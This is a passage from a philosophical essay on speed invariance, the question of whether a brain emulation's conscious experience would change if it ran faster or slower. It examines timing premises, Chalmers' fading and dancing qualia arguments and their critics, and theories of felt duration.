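| 4. Absolute timing | The whole physical process, including how many seconds each part takes | No | No |

Changing the running speed preserves relative timing. Suppose a signal takes 2 milliseconds to travel between two neurons, and the receiving neuron takes 20 milliseconds to react. At a speed factor of 1,000, the signal takes 2 microseconds and the reaction takes 20, so the reaction still takes ten times as long. The simulated woman's stopwatch gave the same reading for the pendulum at every speed for the same reason.

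The durations in seconds have changed, so the absolute-timing premise guarantees neither the same experience nor a different one. Similarly, a cake's taste cannot differ without some physical difference in the cake or its surroundings, but moving the cake to another shelf makes a physical difference without changing the taste.

Each premise in the table is weaker than the one above it, because it requires two runs to match in more ways before it implies that they have the same experience. Anyone who accepts the sequence premise must therefore accept the other three. Someone can accept both the absolute timing premise and speed invariance. Only people who think that runs must match in absolute timing to guarantee the same experience have to doubt speed invariance. They think two runs could share all their organisation and relative timing and still differ in experience because one took longer.

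### A recording of the states

The sequence premise is hard to believe. Suppose engineers save all 600,000 states of the woman's ten minutes with her coffee, then load them into a computer's memory one after another. The computer originally calculated each state from the one before, but during the replay it fetches each state from storage.

Interfering with a state would affect the original run and the replay differently. Suppose an engineer deletes the woman's memory of adding sugar from state 400,000. In the original run, the next sip would surprise her, and the later states would all change. In the replay, state 400,001 would be the same as before, with the memory back in place, because no state in the replay causes the next one. The sequence premise still implies that the replay contains everything she experienced the first time.

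The problem gets worse if we can freely choose which physical conditions count as which states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes John Searle's claim that a wall implements any computer program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. If matching the list were enough, the wall would have the woman's experiences and everyone else's too.

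Computationalists, who think the mind is a computing system, usually reply that a physical system must do more than match a program to implement it. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Chalmers and Jack Copeland, it must also be true that if the system had been in a different state, its next state would have differed in the way the program requires. Neither the wall nor the replay meets this condition. Adding this condition to the sequence premise gives something close to the organisation premise.

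Some critics doubt that events that never happen can affect experience. They imagine replacing an emulation's neurons one at a time with parts that ignore their inputs and play back the firings from an earlier run. Each part still does what it would have done anyway, but by the end no part is responding to any other. If the recording has no experience, the woman's experience must have disappeared during the replacement, even though her states, and therefore her remarks about the coffee, stayed the same.

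Defenders can answer that causes are part of what actually happens. In the original run, one neuron's firing makes the next one fire, whereas in the recording the next one would have fired anyway. This difference is real, but the answer still implies that a woman loses her experience without noticing. That is awkward for anyone who, like Chalmers, supports the organisation premise by arguing that people would notice such a change.

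Whether the recording is conscious hardly affects the question of speed, because speed invariance follows from either the sequence premise or the organisation premise. If the recording is conscious, the objection to the sequence premise fails. If it is not, we need at least the organisation premise.

### Organisation without durations

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by its parts, the possible states of each part, and how each part's state depends on any input and on the previous states of all the parts. In an emulation, the parts might be model neurons, and the rule that computes the next state would supply the dependencies. The definition puts the states in order, since each depends on previous ones, but it doesn't specify any durations.

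Under David Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, a system has the same kind of experience as a conscious system if the two have the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, and are in corresponding states. Taken literally, this means the woman would have the same kind of experience at all three speeds.

Chalmers wants the organisation to be described in enough detail to determine how the system is disposed to behave. If engineers slowed a juggler by a factor of seventeen while the balls kept falling at their usual rate, the juggler would drop them, although the organisation of the juggler's brain would be unchanged. An organisation specified without durations can therefore determine how a system would respond, step by step, to each sequence of inputs, but not how it would cope with a world that does not slow down or speed up with it. That limitation makes no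 difference in a closed run, where the system does not interact with an outside world.

Other people may find the organisation premise too permissive even for closed runs. Suppose a computer takes a microsecond per step while the woman looks at her cup and a minute per step while she drinks. Or suppose that within each step it updates her visual neurons almost instantly and the rest far more slowly. In both cases her functional organisation is the same as in an evenly paced run, so the premise implies the same experience. Someone who thinks the rhythm of brain activity matters to experience will want to add relative timing to the premise. With that addition, the uneven runs might feel different to her, but a uniformly slowed run would not.

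### The argument from computational equivalence

One argument for ignoring clock time starts from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules. Its description specifies the order of its configurations and nothing else about time. Engineers could build the same machine from silicon, from slower vacuum tubes or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, from even slower pulleys and levers. Weiskopf (2004) writes in *The Place of Time in Cognition* that "Turing Machine time is just order". We can ask which state follows state 209, but it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spends there.

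In Mogensen's version of the argument, every run of the simulated life performs the same computation. If the mind is essentially a computation of this kind, and elapsed time is not part of the computation, then how long a computer takes to complete it should not affect the mind's character. Mogensen's version concludes that the life feels equally good or bad at every speed.

Mogensen replies that the argument "fetishizes" a well-known limitation of abstract models. A model can leave out timing even when timing matters to the thing being modelled. This omission has long been an objection to the computational theory of mind. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, who wanted to replace computational models with equations describing continuous change, argued in 1995 that an adequate account of cognition must describe "not merely what processes occur but how those processes unfold in time".

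Mogensen's reply is a good one to anyone who infers that minds do not need a clock because a Turing machine does not have one. Someone else might accept the organisation premise for independent reasons and then choose a timeless model because it leaves out what they already consider irrelevant. Chalmers reasons in this order in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011). He starts from the claims that mentality depends on patterns of causal organisation and that computation can specify such patterns, and concludes that the right computation is enough for a mind. Mogensen's reply shows that the Turing machine provides no extra support for that starting point, but does not refute it.

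A related defence, which Weiskopf attributes to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, distinguishes a kind of mental event from its instances. Each time someone divides 256 by 16 in their head, the act takes a certain amount of time. On this view, that time is a property of the brain or machine doing the division and is not part of what dividing 256 by 16 is. Pylyshyn would say this even if every possible mind took equally long.

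Long division is a favourable example for the argument because a process counts as division by how its answer relates to the starting numbers. A toothache produces no answer, and one could reasonably think that lasting for some time is part of what it is to ache. Weiskopf and Pylyshyn are discussing how to explain thinking and behaviour, so extending their point to experience takes a further argument.

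### Adding time to the model

Van Gelder and Port thought it futile to add time to a model that was essentially timeless. Computationalists reply that they can do so easily. Weiskopf describes a "supplemented" model, which combines a list of basic operations with assumptions about how long each one takes. If operation i takes dᵢ seconds, a process of N operations takes

T = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N

and a psychologist can compare T with the time people actually need.

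Critics object that a theorist could choose whatever durations fit. Weiskopf answers that the same operation should take the same time in other tasks, so a further experiment can count against the choice. He also points out that Decision Field Theory, a model the critics admire, has the same kind of adjustable number. The model describes how a person weighs a choice by comparing pairs of possible consequences. The number, h, is the time spent on one pair before attention moves to the next, and the model's designers set it by fitting the data.

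Adding a time per step, h, to a model lets psychologists predict durations, but leaves open whether experience depends on the ratios between those durations or on their length in seconds. Suppose someone needs 20 comparisons to choose a holiday. If h is 50 milliseconds, the decision takes one second. If h is 25 milliseconds, it takes half a second, but the person considers the same consequences in the same order and books the same hotel. Psychologists express h in milliseconds to predict readings on a laboratory clock. Since their volunteers' brains all run at roughly the same speed, a good fit to the data cannot show that the milliseconds themselves matter to experience.

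Replacing the computational model with a dynamical one, as van Gelder and Port wanted, would not settle this either. A continuously changing system, like a program, still goes through the same states in the same order when all of it speeds up or slows down equally. Van Gelder and Port also object that mental states change continuously while a computer's states change in jumps. Weiskopf replies that a physical change, such as a chemical drifting a minute distance across a synapse, need not be a mental change. Even if mental states do change continuously, they could still do so at half the speed.

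The examples in this debate mostly concern relative timing. Weiskopf mentions a listener who has to work out the structure of one sentence before more speech arrives. This is a real limit for a person in a conversation, but in the simulated kitchen, a radio would slow down with its listener, just as the stopwatch slows down with the pendulum.

Another of his examples comes from Scott Kelso's experiments, in which people wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At low rates, they can move the fingers either in step or in opposition, but above a certain rate they switch abruptly to one preferred pattern. The switch depends on how fast the metronome beats compared with the person's nerves and muscles, though it seems at first to depend on seconds. Suppose it happens at two beats per second. If we emulated the person and the metronome at double speed, it would happen at four beats per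 second by the technician's clock and still at two by a clock in the simulation.

Rhythms that carry information in the brain could still do so in an emulation that runs at a different speed. Weiskopf reports Andy Clark's suggestion that oscillations in neural activity might themselves act as symbols. An emulation would then have to reproduce the oscillations accurately. But the neurons that respond to them would speed up or slow down by the same factor, so each oscillation would have the same effect as before.

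Someone who thinks experience depends on relative timing has arguably moved only a short distance from computational functionalism, the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to this view, notes that a timing requirement conflicts with the letter of this view, though perhaps not its spirit, because theorists usually define an algorithm purely by its transitions between states.

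Mogensen concludes that we should presume any timeless model of the basis of consciousness to be incomplete. He may be right, but such a model may lack only relative timing, in which case speed invariance still follows. Refuting speed invariance would require an argument that experience also depends on how many seconds the underlying processes take. Mogensen does not argue this in his reply, because he aims only to defeat the argument from computation.

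### A brain at double speed

One proposed repair of the argument does not rely on computation. It compares two brains that go through the same physical events in the same order, one in half the time. In the faster brain, signals travel twice as fast and the intervals between firings are half as long. On this proposal, any plausible theory of consciousness should treat the two brains alike, whether or not the theory describes the mind as a computer.

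A version of Mogensen's objection applies here too. Calling the events "the same" leaves out how long they take. Someone who thinks experience depends on absolute timing will say that an electrical impulse lasting half a millisecond and one lasting a full millisecond are different physical events. The example therefore doesn't prove that the experiences are the same. But the brains share all their organisation and relative timing, so anyone who thinks their experiences differ must attribute the difference to absolute duration.

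Physical law seems to forbid such a pair if the brains are made of the same material. Doubling every speed in a mechanical system takes four times the force, because each change of velocity must be twice as large and happen in half the time. But the forces between the atoms in a brain are fixed. Heating the brain would not help. The average speed of molecules rises with the square root of absolute temperature, so doubling it would mean heating the brain from 310 to 1,240 kelvin (about 970 degrees Celsius). Even gentle warming would speed up some chemical reactions more than others.

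Relativity does not provide a pair either. To people on Earth, the brain of an astronaut passing at 87% of the speed of light would be running at half speed, but so would the astronaut's watch, and objective duration is the time the watch shows. If we imagined different laws of nature that made everything happen twice as fast, as on Speeded-Up Earth, the clock beside the brain would run fast too.

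We can often learn what we think matters by imagining things nobody could build, so the impossibility of an exact pair is not a decisive objection. But it does make the repair less independent of the argument from computation than it looked. A faster brain that someone could build would need different materials, such as electronic neurons that copy the firing of real ones but not their chemistry. We would then have to decide which level of detail counts as "the same events". If we choose the level that captures the neurons' organisation and relative timing, the repair relies on multiple realizability, just as the argument from computation did.

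When engineers halve the clock rate of an ordinary computer's processor, its transistors generally switch as quickly as before and then stay idle longer before the next tick. The simulated neurons all take twice as long to advance, so their relative timing is unchanged, but the relative timing of the electrical events inside the chip changes. Speed invariance therefore follows from the relative-timing premise only if the neurons' timing is the timing that matters. Someone who thought the ratio of switching time to idle time also mattered could accept the premise and still expect the slower run to feel different.

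### Reasons for thinking that seconds matter

The best-developed philosophical argument for absolute timing starts from how experience unfolds. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) defends what he calls the naive view, that experience itself has the temporal properties it presents. For example, when we hear two knocks in succession, our experience of the first comes before our experience of the second. On this view, if someone experiences a kettle's whistle as lasting two seconds, the experience also lasts two seconds. In the slowest run, the woman's experience of the whistle takes 34 seconds, so it could not present the whistle as lasting two, and speed invariance would be false.

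This argument requires experience to present durations in seconds, and Phillips thinks it does not. He applies the naive view to order, simultaneity and relative duration, and a uniform change of speed preserves all of these. The woman's experience of a long whistle still lasts longer than her experience of a short one. He also suggests that the basic units of experience last about half a second. If all experience required units of that length, the fast run might not meet the requirement, because it simulates half a second in half a millisecond. But the figure comes from thinking about human perception, so it may only reflect the speed of human brains, which is about the same for everyone.

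There are also alternatives to the naive view. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) attributes the feeling that time flows to how short "moments" within an experience point to one another and fuse into longer ones. On this account, a moment feels extended because of its relations to other moments, and those relations correspond to a structure of causes in the brain. This can explain why a whistle feels long without requiring the experience to last as long as the whistle seems to.

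Other recent arguments against computational accounts of consciousness appeal to physical time or physical dynamics. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him saying that an algorithm would be the same with "a microsecond or a million years between any state transition", whereas time for living things is "physical, continuous and inescapable". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) presents Lerchner's related view that consciousness requires certain physical dynamics to occur, just as a storm requires moving air and moisture and not merely a description of them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the idea that the hardware's physical parts must influence one another in an integrated way, which conventional clock-driven processors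 may not achieve.

If these arguments succeed, they count against emulations on ordinary computers at every speed, including a brain's speed. They do not show that a system with the right physical dynamics would have different experiences if it ran uniformly slower. Campero and colleagues treat the claim that physical time constrains experience separately, as an objection to computational functionalism that leaves digital consciousness possible, since a digital mind could run at whatever speed experience required.

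Lerchner's comparison with a storm helps show what a case for absolute timing would need. If a hurricane's winds drop from 50 metres per second to 25, they push on a house with a quarter of the force and do less damage. But if a simulation of the storm and the house is slowed to half speed, the forces holding the house together are also a quarter as strong by the technician's measurements, so the same tiles come off the roof. Likewise, in a closed run, everything the mind's activity could affect slows down with it, so someone who believes in absolute timing has to explain why the number of seconds should still affect the experience.

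## Do Chalmers' replacement arguments cover changes of speed?

If experience depends only on functional organisation, a mind will have the same experience at any speed. The two best-known arguments for that premise come from Chalmers, who imagines surgeons replacing parts of a brain with silicon chips. Both arguments compare different materials running at the same speed, so they only indirectly support the claim that speed makes no difference to experience. Chalmers concedes that one of them has a gap concerning speed.

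Chalmers' arguments are about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. He calls two systems functional isomorphs if they have the same functional organisation and are in corresponding states, so a sleeping twin is not an isomorph of a waking one. He accepts that we can imagine, without contradiction, an isomorph of a person that has different qualia or none, but he claims that the laws of nature rule it out. He offers the arguments as reasons to find these alternatives implausible, not as proofs.

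### Fading qualia

Suppose that Robot is a silicon isomorph of a man called Dave, and that Robot feels nothing because silicon cannot produce experience. Surgeons turn Dave into a copy of Robot by replacing his neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that used to reach the neuron, computes the neuron's response and passes it on in a form the neighbouring cells can use. Neighbouring chips can exchange digital signals directly. Dave's functional organisation stays the same throughout, so he behaves just as he would have without the surgery.

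In the thought experiment, each version of Dave watches the same basketball game with a headache. If the original has vivid experiences and the last version has none, the experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.

If Dave's experience vanished at a single replacement, surgeons could make everything he sees and hears blink on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth. Chalmers thinks no known law of nature contains a jump like this, and that any point chosen for it would be arbitrary. The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez reply with an equation in which a tiny drop in the number of active neurons can make the vividness of experience collapse. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) answers that they give no reason to think experience obeys such an equation, and that even in their example vividness falls continuously to zero.

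If the experience faded, there would be a version halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe praises the bright red shirts, but they look pale pink to him. He complains about noise that he hears as a distant rumble and a headache that he feels as only the mildest twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Joe can still distinguish every shade of red that Dave can, whereas people falling asleep lose their abilities as their experience fades, and they do not usually believe that they are wide awake.

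John Searle suggested that the patient might realise what was happening but be unable to say so. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could produce this realisation. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they helped to produce Dave's thoughts about basketball, and nobody who doubts that silicon can think would say that the chips are producing the new thoughts.

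Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience is as vivid as Dave's, and that Robot is conscious after all. But Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red, and the versions in between might see shades of purple. Those versions would call the shirts "red", as Dave does, but they would be right that the shirts looked bright and differed in shade, so there would be nothing absurd about their case. Chalmers therefore needs another argument to show that isomorphs have the same kind of experience.

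### Dancing qualia

Suppose Robot does see blue. The surgeons make versions of Dave with 10% of the brain replaced, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so at least two neighbouring versions must have noticeably different experiences, even though their brains differ by only a tenth. For simplicity, suppose these are the original Dave, who sees red, and the version with 10% replaced, who sees blue.

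The surgeons take the silicon circuit that makes the difference in experience and install it in Dave's head as a backup, next to the neurons it copies. Both circuits receive the same signals, so the backup is always in the right state to take over. A switch determines which circuit affects the rest of the brain.

Dave looks at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. His experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back again, but the rest of his brain receives the same signals as before, so he does not flinch, remark on it or even think anything is odd. Chalmers considers this harder to believe than Joe's mistake, because the change is large and sudden and Dave is looking straight at the apple. He adds that if a change of material could do this, our own qualia might be dancing now, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing, and that we dismiss this possibility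 because we think we would notice.

The switch must control only a small part of the brain. If it controlled half, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Chalmers thinks 20% or 25% might be safe. But smaller parts require more steps, and a slight difference between Dave and Robot could be spread over them. If d is the smallest difference a person can notice, a total change of almost 10d could go unnoticed over ten steps, but only about 4d over four. The argument might not rule out a small difference, such as a slightly darker red. Chalmers answers that colour experience probably depends mainly on a small area of the brain, which the surgeons could replace all at once without creating a new person.

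### The exception for speed

The dancing qualia argument requires both circuits to work in the same brain, which they could not do if one were much faster. Suppose a neuron's voltage leaks away with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and two signals reach it 10 milliseconds apart. About 37% of the first signal's effect remains when the second arrives, so together they may make the neuron fire. In a silicon copy running 1,000 times faster, the time constant is 10 microseconds. Signals from the rest of Dave's brain still arrive 10 milliseconds apart, so the first signal's effect is gone before the second arrives. The copy might never fire, and Dave's sight would fail.

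Chalmers acknowledges this problem and suggests slowing the fast system down before the experiment, so that the surgeons compare Dave's neurons with silicon running at the same speed. If the argument works, the two produce the same experience. But the surgeons cannot use the switch to compare the slowed silicon with the same silicon at full speed, so speed alone could still change the experience.

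Chalmers says a change of speed might at most invert qualia. He presumably thinks it could not eliminate them because the series of gradual changes in his fading qualia argument could include small changes of speed. He dismisses inversion in one sentence, saying it would seem "quite arbitrary" for speed to invert qualia when nothing else could.

This gap is minor if the question is whether silicon can be conscious, but large if it is whether experience stays the same at different speeds. The simulated woman's three runs use the same program and could use the same chips, so speed may be the only difference between them. The dancing argument can show that her chips produce the same experience as neurons at one speed. We have to rely on Chalmers's remark about arbitrariness to conclude that her experience is the same at the other speeds.

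### Is arbitrariness a good enough reason?

The remark is persuasive about colour. If slowing a mind by a factor of 17 changed its experience of red to blue, we would want to know why the change happened at 17 rather than 16, and why it was to blue rather than green.

A uniform change of speed preserves relative timing, so it could change the colours experienced in a closed run only if the laws connecting physical processes with experience included a fixed duration. Such a law is possible, since some physical processes do have fixed durations. Carbon-14, for example, has a half-life of about 5,700 years. But we have no evidence for such a law, and one without a fixed duration would be simpler. That is a good reason to think an inversion is unlikely, and Chalmers claims little more than that it is unlikely.

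Chalmers' argument also leaves open whether qualia depend on a person's history. For example, someone born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physically identical twin born in the north sees red. Chalmers has a stronger reply to this possibility, which is that it would require the distant past to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the present. That reply does not work for speed, because a system's speed is a present physical fact about it.

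The words "when nothing else could" are also weaker than they look. They depend on the dancing argument having already ruled out every other non-functional influence on qualia. Even if it has, speed is left over because the switch cannot test it, not because Chalmers picked it at random. Ruling out every other influence would suggest, but not prove, that organisation alone determines experience.

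Arbitrariness is a much weaker objection to the idea that speed changes felt duration. Lee imagines a choice between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. In one of them, all the patient's neural processing runs at twice its normal rate. He thinks most people would expect that session to feel like two ordinary hours, and would choose the normal-speed one. Speed invariance gives the same answer, because the fast brain goes through two hours' worth of states. But an opponent could propose that felt duration matches clock time. The fast session would then feel like one hour, and the woman's ten minutes with her coffee would feel like nearly three hours in the slowest run. This rule might be false, but it is simple and doesn't require an unexplained choice like blue over green.

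Lee's own theory provides a better reason to reject the rule. He argues that the brain gathers information about the order and length of events and recodes it into a form that represents them all at once. A long note sounds long because of what the brain represents, just as the words "boil for three minutes" mean three minutes however long they take to read. If so, we have no reason to expect the note to sound longer when the brain is slowed down. Lee concedes that, on this theory, five minutes and fifteen minutes of steady pain would not differ in any felt quality of their own.

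It is also easier to believe that someone could miss a change in felt duration than a change from red to blue. Mogensen imagines a mind that forgets everything after a second and cannot tell whether its pain is the kind that lasts one minute or two. Chalmers could object that this mind has a defective memory, while the woman's works normally. But her memory contains the same information at every speed, so it cannot help her compare one speed with another.

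### Could experience become indeterminate?

In his remark about speed, Chalmers assumes that material makes no difference, so it matters whether the replacement arguments show this. He once thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers now prefers the fading qualia argument. This weakens the case for speed invariance, because the fading qualia argument alone cannot rule out that isomorphs have different kinds of experience.

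Mogensen thinks we can also resist the fading argument. Suppose consciousness is a certain pattern of brain activity, so that only brains can have it. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing in Dave's skull is a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is certainly no bronze of anyone else.

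On this view, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, such as seeing pale pink. He is therefore not a conscious person who is badly wrong about what he feels. He may wrongly believe that he is definitely conscious, but without agreed examples of borderline consciousness, we can't tell whether that would be surprising.

Some philosophers, including Chalmers, find it intuitive that consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen answers that evolution moved in small steps from single cells to people, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life would be very hard to believe. He also argues that even a sharp cut-off need not be absurd. If someone repeatedly copies the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in fainter and fainter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just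 as bright until there is no sentence left. Dave's experience might likewise present bright shirts until it disappears.

The reply needs a further assumption, because the surgeons could replace all the neurons that handle vision first. If the untouched neurons were conscious by themselves, the patient would hear the crowd and see nothing, while insisting that he could see the game. Mogensen therefore assumes holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. On this view, either the patient has the entire experience, or he has none of it, or there is no definite answer.

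Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it. One reason to reject it is Victor Lamme's theory that activity in a small region at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. Mogensen points out that people might be unable to report such experiences, which would undermine Chalmers's assumption that rational people can judge their own experience accurately. Mogensen allows that a defender of Chalmers's argument may find other reasons to reject holism.

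His reply helps people who think that only brains can be conscious. It doesn't help someone who thinks that silicon can be conscious but that its speed affects what it feels, because a chip is still silicon at any speed.

### A change without an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a different objection to the dancing argument in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. When the switch flips, a system containing the silicon circuit takes over from one containing the neural circuit. The new system's experience differs from the old one's, but it does not follow that either system experiences the difference. Chalmers has not ruled out the possibility that the switch alternates between two subjects.

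Chalmers replies that this is why he limits the switch to a tenth of the brain. Replacing a small piece of visual cortex does not seem enough to turn Dave into someone else, and the surgeons could reduce the share to 5% if a tenth seemed too much. If Dave is the same person throughout, his experience changes and he fails to notice.

But van Heuveln and colleagues also explain why Dave would not notice. To see that the apple has changed colour, he must remember how it looked before. They argue that remembering a colour uses some of the same parts of the brain as seeing it, so after the switch the silicon circuit also produces the memory, and Dave remembers the apple as the same blue he now sees.

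They support this with a version in which the whole brain changes from neurons to silicon in an instant. The silicon brain would be exactly the same if no neural brain had come before it, so the earlier experience cannot make it feel that anything has changed. Chalmers can object that replacing a whole brain, unlike replacing a tenth of one, may create a new person. But the point about memory does not depend on replacing the whole brain.

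Chalmers already agrees that Dave would notice nothing, so this account does not refute him. He objects to the idea that an attentive person could be so wrong, and on this account Dave is also wrong about how the apple looked a second ago. But the error is less mysterious given that Dave has no independent record of the earlier colour. The same could be true of felt duration, because when the woman in the slow run thinks back to her first sip, her remembering is slow too.

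### How far to trust self-knowledge

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that rational, attentive people are not badly wrong about their own experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts this even for ordinary people. Some people say they feel their feet in their shoes all day, while others say they feel them only when they think about them. Schwitzgebel argues that this is a real disagreement rather than a difference in their experiences, so at least one side must be seriously mistaken. People also miss large changes in what they see. In some experiments, they failed to notice that someone else had replaced the stranger they were talking to.

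Unlike Dave, people who miss the new stranger could have spotted the change by paying more attention to the face. Schwitzgebel answers that the thought experiment guarantees that attention won't help Dave. He uses a deliberately crude model in which a module at the front of the brain produces judgements about what we are experiencing, based on signals from the back. The silicon circuit sends the same signals as the neurons, so the module will produce the same judgement whether or not the experience has changed.

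He also thinks the fading argument is badly suited to its audience, people who doubt that silicon can be conscious. Because of that doubt, they ignore Robot when it says it is enjoying the game, and they have no obvious reason to trust Joe, whose brain is half silicon. If surgeons replaced the region that produces thirst, the chips would still send the module normal signals, and Joe would sincerely say he was thirsty.

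A defender can point out that Chalmers does not use Joe's word as evidence. Chalmers argues that if Joe's experience had faded, a healthy and rational person would be systematically wrong about it, and that we know of no such people. But everyone we know has a brain made of neurons, so what we know about them may not apply to Joe. Ned Block, whom Mogensen cites, also questions whether Joe is healthy. If Joe's introspection misses most of what he feels, it is faulty, and we cannot assume it works just because his functional organisation is intact.

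Chalmers says there is no point in carrying out the dancing qualia experiment, because he already knows he would report no change. He still expects that doing it would make him more convinced that organisation determines qualia. It should not, because he would give the same report whether or not his qualia had changed. Durham's experiments in Egan's novel prove nothing for the same reason.

Doubts about silicon do not easily apply to speed, since the woman's brain is equally artificial in all three runs. In each run, she believes her coffee break felt like ten minutes. If felt duration matches clock time, she is right at the speed of a human brain and wrong at every other speed, although her reasoning is just as good. Anyone who thinks speed changes felt duration has to accept this kind of error, which Chalmers found so hard to believe in Joe's case.

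## What would happen to experience if the speed were changed gradually?

A computer can change the speed of a whole emulation at once, by any amount, so we can apply both of Chalmers's arguments to speed itself. We could not use his switch to compare one mind at two speeds, because a fast circuit would not work inside a slow brain.

### Raising the speed by 1% at a time

Chalmers says the fading argument also covers isomorphs that differ in shape, size or material, as long as someone can construct a series of intermediate cases with the same functional organisation. He doesn't describe such a series for speed, but we can build one on the same pattern. Engineers run the simulated woman's coffee break at a speed factor of 1, then at 1.01, then at 1.0201, and so on. To pass a factor of 1,000, they need N increases, where

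1.01^N > 1,000, so N > ln 1,000 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694.2

After 695 increases, the factor is about 1,008. Neighbouring runs hardly differ. For example, the run at factor 1 takes 600 seconds and the next takes 594.

The engineers could also speed up a single run by 1% about every 862 steps. The woman's ten minutes would then take about 87 seconds of clock time. The induction still holds because the rule for computing the next state does not depend on clock time, so she has the same thoughts at the same steps as in the separate runs.

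Suppose her experience nevertheless changes somewhere in the series. The fading argument counts against this only if the change would leave a rational, attentive person badly wrong about her own experience, so we need to check what she would believe in each case.

| What changes as the speed rises | What she believes in the fastest run | Is she wrong about her experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Her experience fades | The coffee tastes strong | Yes |
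| Her experience vanishes at some speed | The same, if a program without experience can have beliefs | There is no conscious person to be wrong |
| Colours shift but stay as distinct as before | The cup is a darker red than the saucer | Not about how the colours differ |
| Felt duration shrinks | The break felt like ten minutes | Only if there is a fixed standard for how long ten minutes feels |
| Only objective duration shrinks | The kitchen clock has advanced by ten minutes | No |

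### What could change along the way

If her experience fades, then halfway through the series, at a factor of about 32, the coffee might taste like warm water. She would still say it was strong, and stronger than yesterday's. She would be making the same error as Joe, but a sceptic could not explain it by a change of material. Anyone who trusts her judgement at factor 1 would have to explain why it fails at 32.

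The fading argument does not apply in the same way if her experience vanishes all at once. Chalmers allows that a system with no experience could make false claims about it, since "there is nobody in there to be wrong". He argues instead that such a jump would be strange, and this is easy to show with speed. To make the change smaller than one neuron, Chalmers has to imagine replacing a few molecules inside the cell, whereas the engineers only need to adjust a setting. If her experience vanished between two neighbouring speeds, they could try a speed halfway between and keep halving the gap until a change of one part in a billion was enough to remove everything she saw and tasted.

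An opponent could avoid the jump by saying there is no exact speed at which experience stops, just as there is no exact speed at which a breeze becomes a wind. At some speeds, there would be no definite answer to whether she was conscious. This adapts Mogensen's reply to the original fading argument. But whether moving air counts as a wind depends partly on its speed, and the opponent would need a reason to think that whether a mind counts as conscious does too.

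A shift in colour is harder to rule out. The cup might look red at factor 1, purple in the middle of the series and blue at the end. As in Chalmers's series from red to blue, she would still be right about the distinctions she reported. In the accelerating run, she would wrongly believe that the cup had looked the same throughout. But this is an ordinary kind of mistake, since each increase might change the colour by less than she could notice, and people often miss slow changes.

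The same is true if felt duration shrinks. A long kettle whistle would still feel longer than a short one, because both would shrink by the same factor. If she says the break felt as long as her other ten-minute breaks at the same speed, she is right. She is wrong only if ten minutes has a correct felt length that does not depend on the mind's speed.

Most theories of felt duration do not predict that the coffee break would feel shorter. On Phillips's theory that we experience only relative durations, it would feel the same length. Mogensen describes Merino-Rajme's theory that experience comes in short frames, each of which feels like one unit of time. Some researchers link such frames to the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 12 cycles per second. If the emulation produced ten frames per simulated second, the coffee break would contain 6,000 of them at every speed.

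Anyone who predicts that experience would shrink has to say that it has a felt length of its own, tied to clock time. Lee notes that this felt length is supposed to concern how long an experience feels to its subject. If it could shrink a thousandfold without affecting anything the subject thought, said or remembered, it is hard to see why we should call it a feeling. This makes the proposal less attractive but not contradictory, since Joe's faded experience also has no effect on what he thinks.

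### Why the argument has no grip on objective duration

Objective duration shrinks from ten minutes to 0.6 seconds. The fading argument cannot count against this, because the woman isn't wrong about anything she experiences. She bases her statement that ten minutes have passed on the kitchen clock, which she reads correctly.

Whether she also has a false belief about real minutes depends on what she means by "minute". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Hilary Putnam's view that a brain connected since birth to a virtual world would not speak English, even if it seemed to, because its words would not refer to things outside that world. On this view, someone who had always lived in a closed run would use "minute" to mean a minute on a simulated clock, so her belief would be true at every speed. An emulation of a person who grew up with real clocks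 might mean real minutes and so be wrong about the outside world, but not about how the coffee tastes.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would be absurd for her experience to keep its old objective duration while the computer changed speed, because experience would become "jet lagged". Suppose engineers slow the program by a factor of 17 while her experience continues at its normal pace. After ten minutes of clock time, she has experienced the whole coffee break, including the last mouthful, but the program has computed only the first 35 seconds of it.

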